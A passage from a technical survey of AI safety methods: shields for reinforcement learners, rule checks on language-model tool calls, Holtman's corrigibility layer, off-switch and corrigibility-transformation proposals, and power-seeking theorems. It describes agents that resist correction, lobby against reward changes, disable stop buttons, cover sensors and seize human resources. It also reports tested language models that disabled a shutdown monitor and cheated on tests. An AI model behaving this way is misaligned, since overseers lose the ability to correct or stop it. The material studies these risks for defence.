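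4. In the remaining states, permit exactly those actions that do not lead to a lost state.

Suppose the valve is closed and the tank holds 94 litres. If the agent opens the valve, the valve must stay open for three seconds. In the worst case nobody draws any water, and the level rises to 96, 98 and then 100, which is an overflow. From 93 litres the level reaches only 99, and the agent can then close the valve. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank in three seconds, while closing it at 4 leaves at least 1 litre, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

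Alshiekh and colleagues prove two things about every shield computed this way. First, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. Second, the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action creates a chance of a violation that no later choice can remove. Neither proof depends on how the learner works, so both still hold as the agent learns.

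An engineer can place the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after the learner, where it replaces unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions even after training, because the shield always corrects them. The shield must therefore stay in place when the agent is deployed.

### Experiments with shields

The 2017 experiments were small:

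| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes, and at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 s | only unshielded robots incurred penalties |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes | 0.6 s | only unshielded robots incurred penalties |
| Car driving around a block | no crashes into walls | 2 s | the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one still did at the end of training |
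| Water tank | as above | under 1 s | both learners found an optimal policy, the shielded one much sooner |

In another test, an agent played the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented all violations and did not change the agent's performance. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. On the two grids, the abstract model described the environment exactly. These tests therefore provide little evidence about how well shields work with poor sensors or rough models. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model.

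*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement by allowing a set of possible values for each transition probability. The agent must satisfy a temporal-logic rule with a chosen probability, even under the least favourable values in these sets. The paper proves that its shield allows every policy that is safe in this sense and no others. Engineers can estimate the sets from samples, but the guarantee then holds with high confidence instead of certainty. In the experiments, agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew, because better estimates let the shield allow more policies.

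*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in a grid world where an agent can slip into lava. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shields kept the agent away from the lava, and it learned to earn a high reward early with only a few violations. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

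### Rules for the tool calls of language models

Language-model agents act through tool calls, such as a request to look up an order or issue a refund. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that these agents work in environments without a complete task-specific model. Without such a model there is no game to solve, so researchers instead check whether the record of past calls would still satisfy the rules if the agent added the proposed call.

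Such a check considers only what has happened so far. Applied to the water tank, it would let the agent open the valve at 94 litres, because this breaks no rule yet. Two seconds later the tank could hold 98 litres, and the agent would then have to risk an overflow or close the valve too early. A customer-service agent is less likely to be left with only bad options, because it can usually decline a request or pass it to a person.

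*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system of this kind. Developers write rules about the sequence of calls, for instance that an agent must identify a customer before it reads an order. The system translates the rules into logic. Before each call, it uses an SMT solver to test whether the call would break a rule. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If the call would break a rule, the language model has to generate another call.

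Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. "Utility" here is the share of tasks the agent completes while following the rules.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

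The 100% compliance follows from the design, which lets through only calls that obey the rules. It shows that the implementation worked on these tasks, but not that the models understood the rules any better. The gain in utility was measured in experiments, and no theorem guarantees it. It was larger for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, whose utility on the shop tasks rose from 25.52% to 53.31%. Although they obeyed every rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed 24.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 failed 29.4%.

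*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) states each rule as a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For refunds, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee might be that the agent never refunds more than the authorised amount. The assumption and guarantee are the φ and ψ of a verification theorem, but here the system checks them on one run at a time. If the service supplies bad data, the system reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

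Their system, ContrAgent, compiles each contract into a finite automaton that can block calls during a run or grade a recorded run afterwards. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two uses agree if the assumption holds and the guarantee only forbids things. They may disagree on a response property, such as a requirement that the agent send a receipt after each refund. No single call breaks this requirement, because the agent could always send the receipt later. The system can report a missing receipt only after the session has ended, which is too late to block any calls.

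Xiao and colleagues found that ContrAgent was competitive with language-model judges and other guardrails on four benchmarks, and far faster per call. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with a company, Sponsio Labs, so independent tests would be useful. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) also studies formal checks on recorded runs, using a temporal logic that can express time limits. Such checks can find violations, but they cannot show what an agent would have done if an action had been blocked.

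In most of this work, people write the rules. Kamath and colleagues report that leading language models can also produce them by translating ordinary English. Xiao and colleagues describe VeriGuard, a system in which a language model writes the policy as code and a verifier checks the code before use.

Either way, someone still has to compare the formal rule with the policy behind it, because the solver will enforce the rule even where the two differ. For example, the shop's policy in τ-bench lets an agent identify customers by email address, or by name and postcode. The rule that Kamath and colleagues print as an example accepts only the email lookup, so on its own it would block an agent that had properly identified a customer by name and postcode.

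### What a shield leaves open

A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstract model describes. If a fault lets 3 litres per second into the water tank, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 102 and overflow the tank. This does not contradict the proof, because in the game that produced the shield, the agent wins automatically once the environment departs from the model. A monitor like those Dennis describes could report that departure.

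Within the model, the agent still maximises its reward. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) states that the learner's objective is the discounted reward of the system with the shield in place. Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms that converge to an optimal policy on ordinary MDPs also converge with a shield. They converge to the best policy among those the shield permits.

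That policy can still be one that nobody wants. Suppose the water heater uses the least energy when the tank is almost empty. The best permitted policy is then to keep only a few litres in the tank. The tank never runs dry or overflows, and the valve lasts, but there is too little water for a bath. The designers wanted hot water, but neither their rule nor their reward included it.

The cleaning robot has the same problem. A shield that blocks it from emptying its bin onto the floor prevents the loop of collecting and dumping dirt. But if its reward depends on the sensor's reading, the robot still covers the sensor, because the shield doesn't block that.

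Once the designers notice this, they can add a rule against covering the sensor. The stricter shield permits only sequences that the old one permitted, so the earlier rules still hold, by the same argument as for Gordon's deletions. But the designers have to solve the game again, because forbidding one more action can leave the robot in a state where it has no permitted action.

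## A safety layer proved to work for every reward function

Once designers have seen a cleaning robot cover its sensor, they can write a better reward function. But the robot scores higher on the old reward if nobody installs the new one, so it, like most utility maximisers, has a reason to obstruct them. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a design that lets people replace the reward while the agent runs, so they don't have to get it right the first time. Under stated conditions, the agent gains nothing by controlling the replacement.

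### The shutdown problem

The simplest way to correct an agent is to switch it off. An agent that earns reward only while it runs gains by disabling its stop button. If its designers make up for the lost reward by giving it some for being stopped, and they give too much, it gains by pressing the button itself.

In a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky used the word "corrigible" for agents that accept correction. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, restates their five desiderata for an agent with a shutdown button:

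1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises its normal utility function.

Soares and colleagues showed that the designs they considered failed the fourth, and they left the problem open.

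Both of Holtman's papers use the example of a factory that can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars per step. At first the agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. The people then turn against petrol cars and change the reward for each petrol car to −2, so the agent's maximum reward per step falls from 20 to 10. The agent can delay the change by lobbying, but it then builds one fewer petrol car per step.

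The designers could remove this incentive by raising the reward for electric cars after the change. In one set of simulations, the agent lobbied for a later change when that reward was 1.5, for an earlier one when it was 2.5, and not at all when it was exactly 2. But the designers would have to set the reward before starting the agent, because if they waited until the day of the change, the agent would gain by influencing their choice. Armstrong's "indifference methods" solve this by having the agent calculate the compensation itself at the moment of the change.

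### Payload, container and balancing term

Holtman's agent has two reward functions. The payload reward function expresses the current goal, and authorised people can upload a new one through an input terminal. The agent maximises the container reward function, which is built in, never changes, and refers to whichever payload is in force.

The state of the world has three parts: the current payload i, the payload p from one step earlier, and everything else, x. When the world moves from x to x′, the container reward is

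> i(x, x′) + V_p − V_i.

V_p is the most reward an agent could expect from the present state if payload p stayed in force forever, and V_i is the corresponding value for payload i. The balancing term, V_p − V_i, is zero unless the payload has just changed, because otherwise i and p are the same.

Suppose the factory runs forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. Petrol cars under the old payload are worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, and electric cars under the new one are worth 100. The people will upload the new payload after the next step, but each step of lobbying delays the upload by one step.

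1. When the change comes, the balancing term pays 200 − 100 = 100.
2. Electric cars earn another 100, so the total is 200, as much as petrol cars would have earned forever.
3. Before the change, the agent therefore expects 200 whether the change comes soon, late or never.
4. Lobbying still costs a petrol car per step, so the agent does better without it.

| Policy | Value without the balancing term | Value with it |
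|---|---|---|
| Never lobby | 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110 | 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200 |
| Lobby at every step | 18/(1 − 0.9) = 180 | 180 |

The balancing term also removes the opposite incentive. If the agent persuaded people to upload a payload worth 1,000, the term would be −800 and the total would still be 200.

### Two proofs

Holtman's first safety property, S1, is that in every state the agent takes the same action as an agent whose current payload will never change. Its one condition, C1, is that the terminal must report the previous payload correctly, so that the next step's p always equals this step's i.

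The proof is by induction on the number of steps the agent has left. The hypothesis is that the protected agent's total value in any state equals V_p, the value under the previous payload.

1. With no steps left, both values are zero.
2. Suppose the hypothesis holds with n steps left, and consider an agent with n + 1. Each action brings a payload reward, the balancing term, and the discounted value of the next state.
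3. By the hypothesis, the value of the next state is its value under the payload that will then be the previous one. By C1, that is the current payload i. Any payload uploaded in the meantime makes no difference.
4. The balancing term depends only on the present state. It adds the same amount to every action, so it cannot affect the choice. What remains is exactly what an agent with i as its permanent payload would maximise, so both agents choose the same action. This is S1 for n + 1 steps.
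5. The best total without the balancing term is V_i. Adding V_p − V_i gives V_p, so the hypothesis also holds for n + 1.

The result also holds for agents that run forever if the discount factor is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, because distant steps then add almost nothing to the total discounted reward.

The second property, S2, is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. Holtman formalizes this by comparing two worlds that differ only in the process that determines future uploads. For example, a committee might decide in one world and a coin toss in the other. S2 holds if the agent acts identically in both.

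S2 requires C1 and also C2, the condition that the copies of i and p inside the agent's computing core affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. A sensor elsewhere in the factory that read i directly from the core would violate C2. By S1, the agent plans as though its payload were permanent. The payload scores only x, and by C2 the future of x does not depend on the signals, so changing the process that generates them cannot change the plan.

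The indifference applies only to the signals. The terminal itself is part of x, so an agent that needed spare parts might take it apart.

### The car factory

Holtman simulated the factory for 25 steps and compared the protected agent with a baseline agent that lacked the balancing term. The simulator gives both agents perfect knowledge of their world and calculates their best actions. Without lobbying, the people change the payload after the sixth step. Each lobbying action delays this change by L steps, where L is the lobbying power.

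| L | Baseline agent | Protected agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | builds petrol cars until the change, then electric cars | the same |
| 0.2 | lobbies once, shortly before the change | never lobbies; change after step 6 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | lobbies at most steps before a much later change | never lobbies; change after step 6 |
| 0.8 and 1 | delays the change until the factory's last step | never lobbies; change after step 6 |
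| 2 | lobbies at every second step from the sixth; no change | never lobbies; change after step 6 |
| 5 | lobbies at every fifth step from the sixth; no change | never lobbies; change after step 6 |

Simple arithmetic explains the pattern for the baseline agent. If the agent lobbied at every step, the change would take about 6/(1 − L) steps, which is 10 for L = 0.4 and 15 for L = 0.6. For L = 0.8 it is 30, which is longer than the factory's lifetime.

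### What the guarantee covers

The proof of S1 covers every set of states and actions, every transition probability that satisfies C1, every bounded reward function and every discount factor below 1, so it is a class result. Like the solver theorem of Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, it is relative to the reward. For example, if the payload is −1 for each unit of dirt the sensor reports, the protected robot still covers its sensor. People can then upload a better payload, but only if they notice in time, and Holtman warns that people may not survive the discovery of some faults.

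The payload can also give the agent a reason to tamper with the button. Holtman simulated an agent that could press or disable its stop button, and varied how doing so affected car production in that step. The agent left the button alone if production fell by 1% and was indifferent if production stayed the same. If production rose by 1%, the best actions were to press the button or disable it. The remedy is to make tampering require a lot of resources. For example, the agent could keep its old reward only while it receives messages signed with a secret key, so that people "press the button" by no longer sending them.

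S1 makes the agent ignore the coming change even when it can predict it exactly, an awkward consequence that Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, the agent stopped production at the sixth step to build extra petrol-car equipment, then never used it because the change came immediately afterwards. In another, it neglected its electric-car equipment, which later broke down and left the agent with nothing useful to do after the change. Holtman's earlier paper adds a sixth desideratum, that the agent must maintain the equipment it will need after a correction. A large penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars made the agent maintain that equipment again.

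Holtman does not prove that the safety layer meets the fourth desideratum, on building other agents. Holtman expects an agent that is unsure of its future tasks to prefer sub-agents it can stop and redirect, and assumes that this will be enough. But the payload does not always give the agent a reason to prefer them. After the change, for example, the factory loses reward for each petrol car but not for each petrol engine, so it has no incentive to ensure that a sub-agent building only engines can be stopped.

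### An agent that still lobbies

In a second version of the factory, the people can also attack it. If it goes on building petrol cars for three steps after the payload changes, they conclude that it is broken and destroy only the petrol-car equipment. The protected agent never provokes the attack, because it switches to electric cars immediately. But at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8, it lobbies to delay the change.

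This happens because, under S1, the agent plans before the change as if it would build petrol cars forever. The attack would hurt an agent that did so, and because the attack follows the change, delaying the change also delays the attack. At low lobbying power, the delay is not worth the lobbying it requires. At a power of 1 or more, an agent that kept building petrol cars could hold off the attack by lobbying after the change, so the real agent does not need to start lobbying beforehand.

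This appears to be the case Holtman has in mind when describing an agent that provably meets all the desiderata but is "less corrigible than we would ideally like". An agent that lobbies against a correction violates the second desideratum as stated in plain English, but it satisfies the formal version, S2, because its lobbying does not depend on who controls the signals. The proof is sound, but S2 does not capture everything people meant by the informal requirement.

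Holtman considers the limitation acceptable because nobody can define a direct measure of manipulation that has no loopholes. The layer needs only signals that engineers can easily provide.

### From the model to a real factory

Holtman also describes a learning agent that builds a model of the world from experience. The model always has a form that satisfies C1 and C2, so S2 holds from the moment the agent starts, even if the model's predictions are poor. An older approach, by Orseau and Armstrong, changes the learning rule so that interruptions do not distort what the agent learns. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), that guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and only in the limit of long learning.

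The proofs hold for all transition probabilities, so they don't depend on a particular physics, but Holtman points out an important exception, the computing core. The model places the core and its software outside the world, where nothing can damage them, but a real core can lose power, and an intruder or the agent itself can corrupt it.

The proposed protection is ordinary engineering. The core stands in a separate building with five metres of mostly empty space around it. Sensors monitor the space, and every payload includes a penalty for entering it. The penalty has to outweigh anything the agent could gain by feeding false car counts into the core, so the payload also caps the reward for cars. But a needlessly large penalty would be harmful, because the agent would divert resources from building cars to guarding the core.

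The protection works only if the agent correctly predicts the penalty. Holtman imagines an agent that paints one of its robots with pink polka dots. The agent has never seen such a robot near the core, and it wrongly predicts that the sensors will almost certainly miss the robot. It therefore sends the robot in to falsify the car count and damages the core, and S2 then no longer holds. Holtman thinks this error is unlikely and says that engineers could test for it in simulation. It would be harder to estimate the risk that the agent makes the factory explode by changing the production line in a way it believes is safe.

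Holtman compares the choice of five metres to a bridge designer's decision to make steel beams three times as strong as the calculations require. That safety factor comes from an industry's rules, experience and judgement rather than from a proof, and Holtman expects the same to be true of advanced AI.

### Deference from uncertainty and from weights

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives an agent a different reason to accept shutdown. The agent tries to maximise a person's utility but knows that its estimate of that utility may be wrong, so it treats the person reaching for the switch as evidence that stopping is better. The argument requires an agent that already aims at the person's utility, and nobody knows how to specify that goal. Even an agent with the right goal may resist shutdown when it has private information, according to a proof by Garber and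 colleagues cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025).

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) drops the uncertainty and rewards deference directly. In each round the agent can act immediately, wait for approval or shut itself down. It maximises a weighted sum of five terms. The example weights below satisfy the conditions of the one-round theorem if an irreversible action scores −1 on the fourth term.

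| Term | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | −1 or 1 | 7 |
| Keeping the off switch usable | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Making only true statements | −1 or 1 | 4 |
| Avoiding irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 3 |
| Doing the task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Waiting instead of acting raises the sum by 2 × 7 = 14 through the first term and leaves the switch usable. The last three terms can change the sum by at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, so the agent always waits.

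The theorem mainly confirms that the weights are far enough apart, since the heaviest one already rewards waiting. Measuring the terms is harder. The third term, for example, requires a reliable way to tell whether each statement is true. Nayebi treats this as an ordinary machine-learning problem and proves that in one round the probability of a violation grows in proportion to the errors.

The theorem for many rounds is much weaker in the July 2025 version. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score for a round. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, while the largest score is more than four times that weight. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent must value the next round at less than a ninth of the present one. Holtman's simulations used a γ of 0.9. The accompanying guarantee that people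 benefit requires the task term to reach its maximum in every case, and even then it allows no error.

Nayebi also proves that no agent maximising the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five desiderata in every world containing an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a large constant. The proof assumes that the agent values those new rewards. The agent in Holtman's earlier paper judges the future by its present reward function, so it would not have the same reason to take the action. Having five separate terms cannot explain why Nayebi's agent succeeds, because the agent adds them into a single number.

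Nayebi also shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An agent can accept every correction and still do harm, or do good while resisting correction. To guarantee a benefit even in one round, Nayebi has to assume that people stop the agent whenever stopping has the higher expected value.

### Letting an agent refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a method for converting nearly any goal into a corrigible one. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching a target. The direct route passes a tile that shuts the robot down half the time, and taking a detour to disable the tile reduces its reward by 1.

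1. Give the robot a free way to refuse shutdown. The detour is now pointless, because refusing achieves the same thing at no cost.
2. Reward each action immediately with the value it would have under the original goal if the robot refused. This is 10 for the direct route and 9 for the detour, whether or not the robot actually refuses.
3. Add a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting shutdown.
4. Have the robot maximise only this immediate reward, so that it gains nothing by surviving to earn more.

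The best choice is to take the direct route and accept shutdown, which scores 10.1. Hudson proves that this works for every goal that does not depend on which goal the agent has, and that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests a change. The performance theorem assumes that the world responds the same way to agents with different goals. Disabling the shutdown channel must also carry a penalty, however small, or the robot will be indifferent to doing it.

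Hudson criticises the methods of Orseau and Armstrong for requiring a model that leaves out the agent or the shutdown signals, and sees a similar problem in Holtman's method. The criticism of Holtman is only partly right. Holtman's model includes the signals, but it leaves out most of the computing core, and C2 restricts how the signals can affect the world.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models. Each model got programming tasks it could pass only by exploiting the tests, and was warned that a monitor would shut it down if its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When told that their goal was to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73.4% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1.0% of the time. They still cheated in 92.2% of cases, compared with 87.0% with the original goal, because the underlying goal was still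 to pass the tests.

The theorem does not explain this result, because nothing shows that the models maximise the goal in their prompt. All these proofs have the same limitation when applied to trained systems. Training might make a model corrigible or teach it to protect its goals. *The Veto Variable* reports arguments for both possibilities but no result that settles the question.

Deciding whose corrections an agent should accept is also difficult. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. S2 does not make this distinction, so a thief who gained access to the terminal could upload a payload, and Holtman's agent would pursue it as it would any other.

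## Theorems about what most utility maximisers do

Holtman's factory needs a safety layer because, without one, its reward gives the agent a reason to resist correction. Several researchers have tried to prove that most other rewards would do the same. They describe an environment, leave the utility function open, and derive what a maximiser would do for all or most utility functions in some class.

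In 2008, before the theorems, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued informally that capable agents with very different goals would behave alike in some respects. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) explains this with an agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. The agent would protect itself and its goal, because there would be fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it or changed its goal. It would also gather matter and energy to make more. The argument hardly changes if the agent wants to cure cancer instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence: some intermediate goals are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

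Some critics reply that nobody can predict what a far more intelligent agent would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that a weak chess player can predict that a strong program will win without being able to predict its next move. Among the critics who do make predictions, Tipler expects powerful agents to leave people alone because resources are so abundant, and Waser expects them to cooperate because trade is also useful for most goals. To compare these views, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model in which an agent can trade, take resources, or leave part of the universe alone.

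### A universe divided into regions

In the model, each region of the universe has a state, and the agent holds a pool of resources. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent divides some or all of its resources among the regions.
2. It chooses an action in each region. The resources it has put there determine which actions are possible.
3. Each region moves to a new state, which depends only on its old state and the action there. It also returns resources to the agent, perhaps more than the agent put in and perhaps fewer.

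When the agent stops, its utility is

> U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent knows all the rules and follows a strategy with the highest possible utility. A resource can be anything that makes more actions possible, such as energy, a machine, or the means to reach a distant region.

Suppose people live in region h, and the agent is indifferent to h, meaning that U_h is the same for every state of that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent still will not ignore the people if h contains a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that yields new resources without using any up. They give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, since every single action must return at least what the agent put in.

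Let u be the highest utility the agent can reach in the other regions without resources from h. The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent is indifferent to h.
- The cheap lunch needs only resources that the agent's plan for the other regions leaves free.
- The new resources arrive in time to support that plan, and the plan achieves more than u.

Every optimal strategy then takes resources from h. A strategy that takes nothing from h achieves at most u elsewhere, while the strategy with the cheap lunch achieves more than u elsewhere. The two are worth the same inside h, because the agent values all states of h equally, so the strategy with the cheap lunch is better overall. The agent doesn't need to be hostile to the people to take their resources, because it benefits from the resources and gains nothing by leaving them.

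If the resources are of no use elsewhere, some optimal strategy still takes them, but another may not. A further theorem covers an agent that does care about h. If the best and worst states of h differ in utility by at most Δ, the agent still takes resources from h whenever they let it achieve more than u + Δ elsewhere.

These class results resemble the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which an agent drains whatever its proxy leaves out.

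### Four bits that people want to keep

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or vice versa. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

In a case small enough to solve by hand, region h starts as 0110 with weight w, and region g starts as 0000 with weight 1. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn two bits of g to change the other two, so g ends with two 1s. If it burns all of h, it can change all four bits of g.

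| Weight of h | What the agent does to h | Final state of h | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | burns everything | XXXX | 4 |
| between 0.5 and 1 | burns the 0s and keeps the 1s | X11X | 3 + 2w |
| above 1 | changes the 0s into 1s | 1111 | 1 + 4w |
| never optimal | leaves it alone | 0110 | 2 + 2w |

The utility of h can vary by up to 4w, so the theorem for agents that care applies when 4 > 2 + 4w, or w < 0.5. Above that, the theorem no longer applies, but the agent still changes the region. If the people in h want to keep the pattern 0110, no weight will protect it, because the agent turns their region into fuel when w is low and fills it with 1s when w is high.

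Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the critics. The availability of energy elsewhere would not protect the Earth, because an agent could take both. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, so Tipler would have to show that collecting it takes more resources than it yields. Waser's argument holds only as long as the agent gains more from trade than from force.

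Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems are easy to prove. Applying them is harder. The agent in the model is practically omniscient and is not part of the world it acts on, and other agents appear only as part of the rules for each region. Applying the result to a real machine requires showing that a cheap lunch exists and that the machine could find it.

### Eighteen ways out of twenty-four

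*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes a Markov decision process without its reward function and compares how many reward functions would make each action optimal. It does not assume that the agent is indifferent to anything.

In a simple example, an agent must go left or right at a fork. Left leads to a single end state, A, where it stays forever. Right leads through a corridor to three end states, B, C and D, and the agent can stay forever in whichever it picks. The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the end state matters.

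The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and the agent always goes to the state with reward 4. If that state is A, the other three rewards can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so 6 assignments favour going left and the other 18 favour going right. Any four different rewards give the same result.

Turner and colleagues prove their theorem by swapping rewards, which works even where counting is impractical. If an assignment favours left, exchanging the rewards of A and B moves the highest reward to B, so the new assignment favours right. The swap never turns two different assignments into the same one, so each assignment that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Assignments that favour left can therefore never outnumber those that favour right.

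The swap works because the right branch contains a copy of the left one. An outcome here is the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. One branch contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every outcome available in the smaller branch into one available in the larger. The agent's remaining options must also share no states with either branch.

"Most" has a special meaning in this theorem. For any reward function, Turner and colleagues consider the family of all functions made by shuffling its values among the states. Most reward functions favour right if, in every such family, at least as many members favour right as favour left. The two counts can be equal, for instance when all the rewards are equal. If the larger branch also has an extra outcome that could be the single best one, more members favour right than left in at least some families.

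A single swap guarantees only that right gets at least half of the decided cases, which is weaker than the 18 out of 24 in the example. There, A can be swapped with B, C or D, so each assignment that favours left has three partners that favour right. Turner and colleagues suspect that more swaps generally mean a stronger tendency, but leave the question open.

The same definition applies when a designer does not know the reward function and has only a probability distribution over reward functions. If shuffling rewards among states does not change that distribution, going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left.

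With a discount factor below 1, timing also matters, so the copy must match the original step by step. It doesn't in the example, because only the right branch has a corridor. If the left branch had one too, swapping the two corridors along with A and B would restore the match, and the theorem would hold for every discount factor. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next step, so it compares the two corridors, and the utility functions split evenly between left and right. As γ approaches 1, the share that favours right approaches three quarters.

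### From more options to avoiding shutdown

Designers often model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, like A. If the agent could stay forever in at least one other state, then for most reward functions, average reward is highest somewhere other than shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' example from the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost remains in one "game over" state, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. Avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions on these states, although few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

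The result concerns where an agent ends up, not what it passes through. A robot will tend not to stay forever at one particular spot in a room, but it may well cross that spot. It cannot pass through shutdown in the same way, because it cannot come back.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

> POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

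where V*(s) is the highest value the agent can achieve from s under reward function R, and the average covers many reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent cannot influence the reward of the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, end state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. For γ close to 1, the corridor on the right has a power of about 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

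The action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with power 3/4, and going north-east leads to a state with power 2/3. But when rewards are drawn at random, going north-east is optimal two thirds of the time, because going north is usually a detour.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents seldom find the optimal policy, and this can reverse the prediction. Turner and colleagues describe a world in which the left branch has two end states that are easy to find. The right branch has three, but the agent can reach two of them only by picking a particular action for each from an astronomical number. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will probably never find those two states, so in practice it has more power on the left. They therefore also define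 power relative to the best policy an agent knows.

The swapping argument does not require an optimal agent. Suppose the agent at the original fork accepts any end state worth at least 3 and picks at random between the two that qualify. Swapping the rewards of A and B then swaps the agent's chances of ending up in each. Over all 24 reward assignments, it ends at A a quarter of the time and in the right branch three quarters of the time. An agent that ignored the rewards and picked an end state at random would do the same. Both agents usually end up in the right branch because it has most of the end states, and this requires no skill.

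The theorems apply even less directly to trained agents. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, quotes a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, who expect that advanced reinforcement learning would produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function, though they call this speculation. Their expectation assumes that changing the training reward would correspondingly change the agent's own goals, which neither paper proves.

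### How much power, and at whose expense

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that these theorems do not support the conclusion for which people most often cite them, that AI may permanently disempower humanity. He separates three claims:

- **Goal realisation:** certain things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
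- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that artificial agents would cause a catastrophe has to show that they would lack such competing concerns or have them only weakly.

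Thorstad finds the theorem about indifferent agents true but unsurprising, just as it is unsurprising that he grinds coffee beans every morning when he does not care about them. For agents that do care about people, the result depends on how much they care, and he sees no reason to expect them to care too little. Designers choose the weight of the human region and could make it large. They could also instruct the agent to ignore any action that people would probably judge catastrophic.

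The four-bit example shows that a large weight would not be enough. The weight stops the agent from burning region h, but the agent then fills h with 1s, so the designers also have to describe correctly what people want there. A ban on catastrophic actions has a similar weakness, since the agent would have to predict how people would judge actions that nobody has yet considered. Thorstad is still right about the burden of proof. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, but they take this from earlier writers, and their theorems do not prove it.

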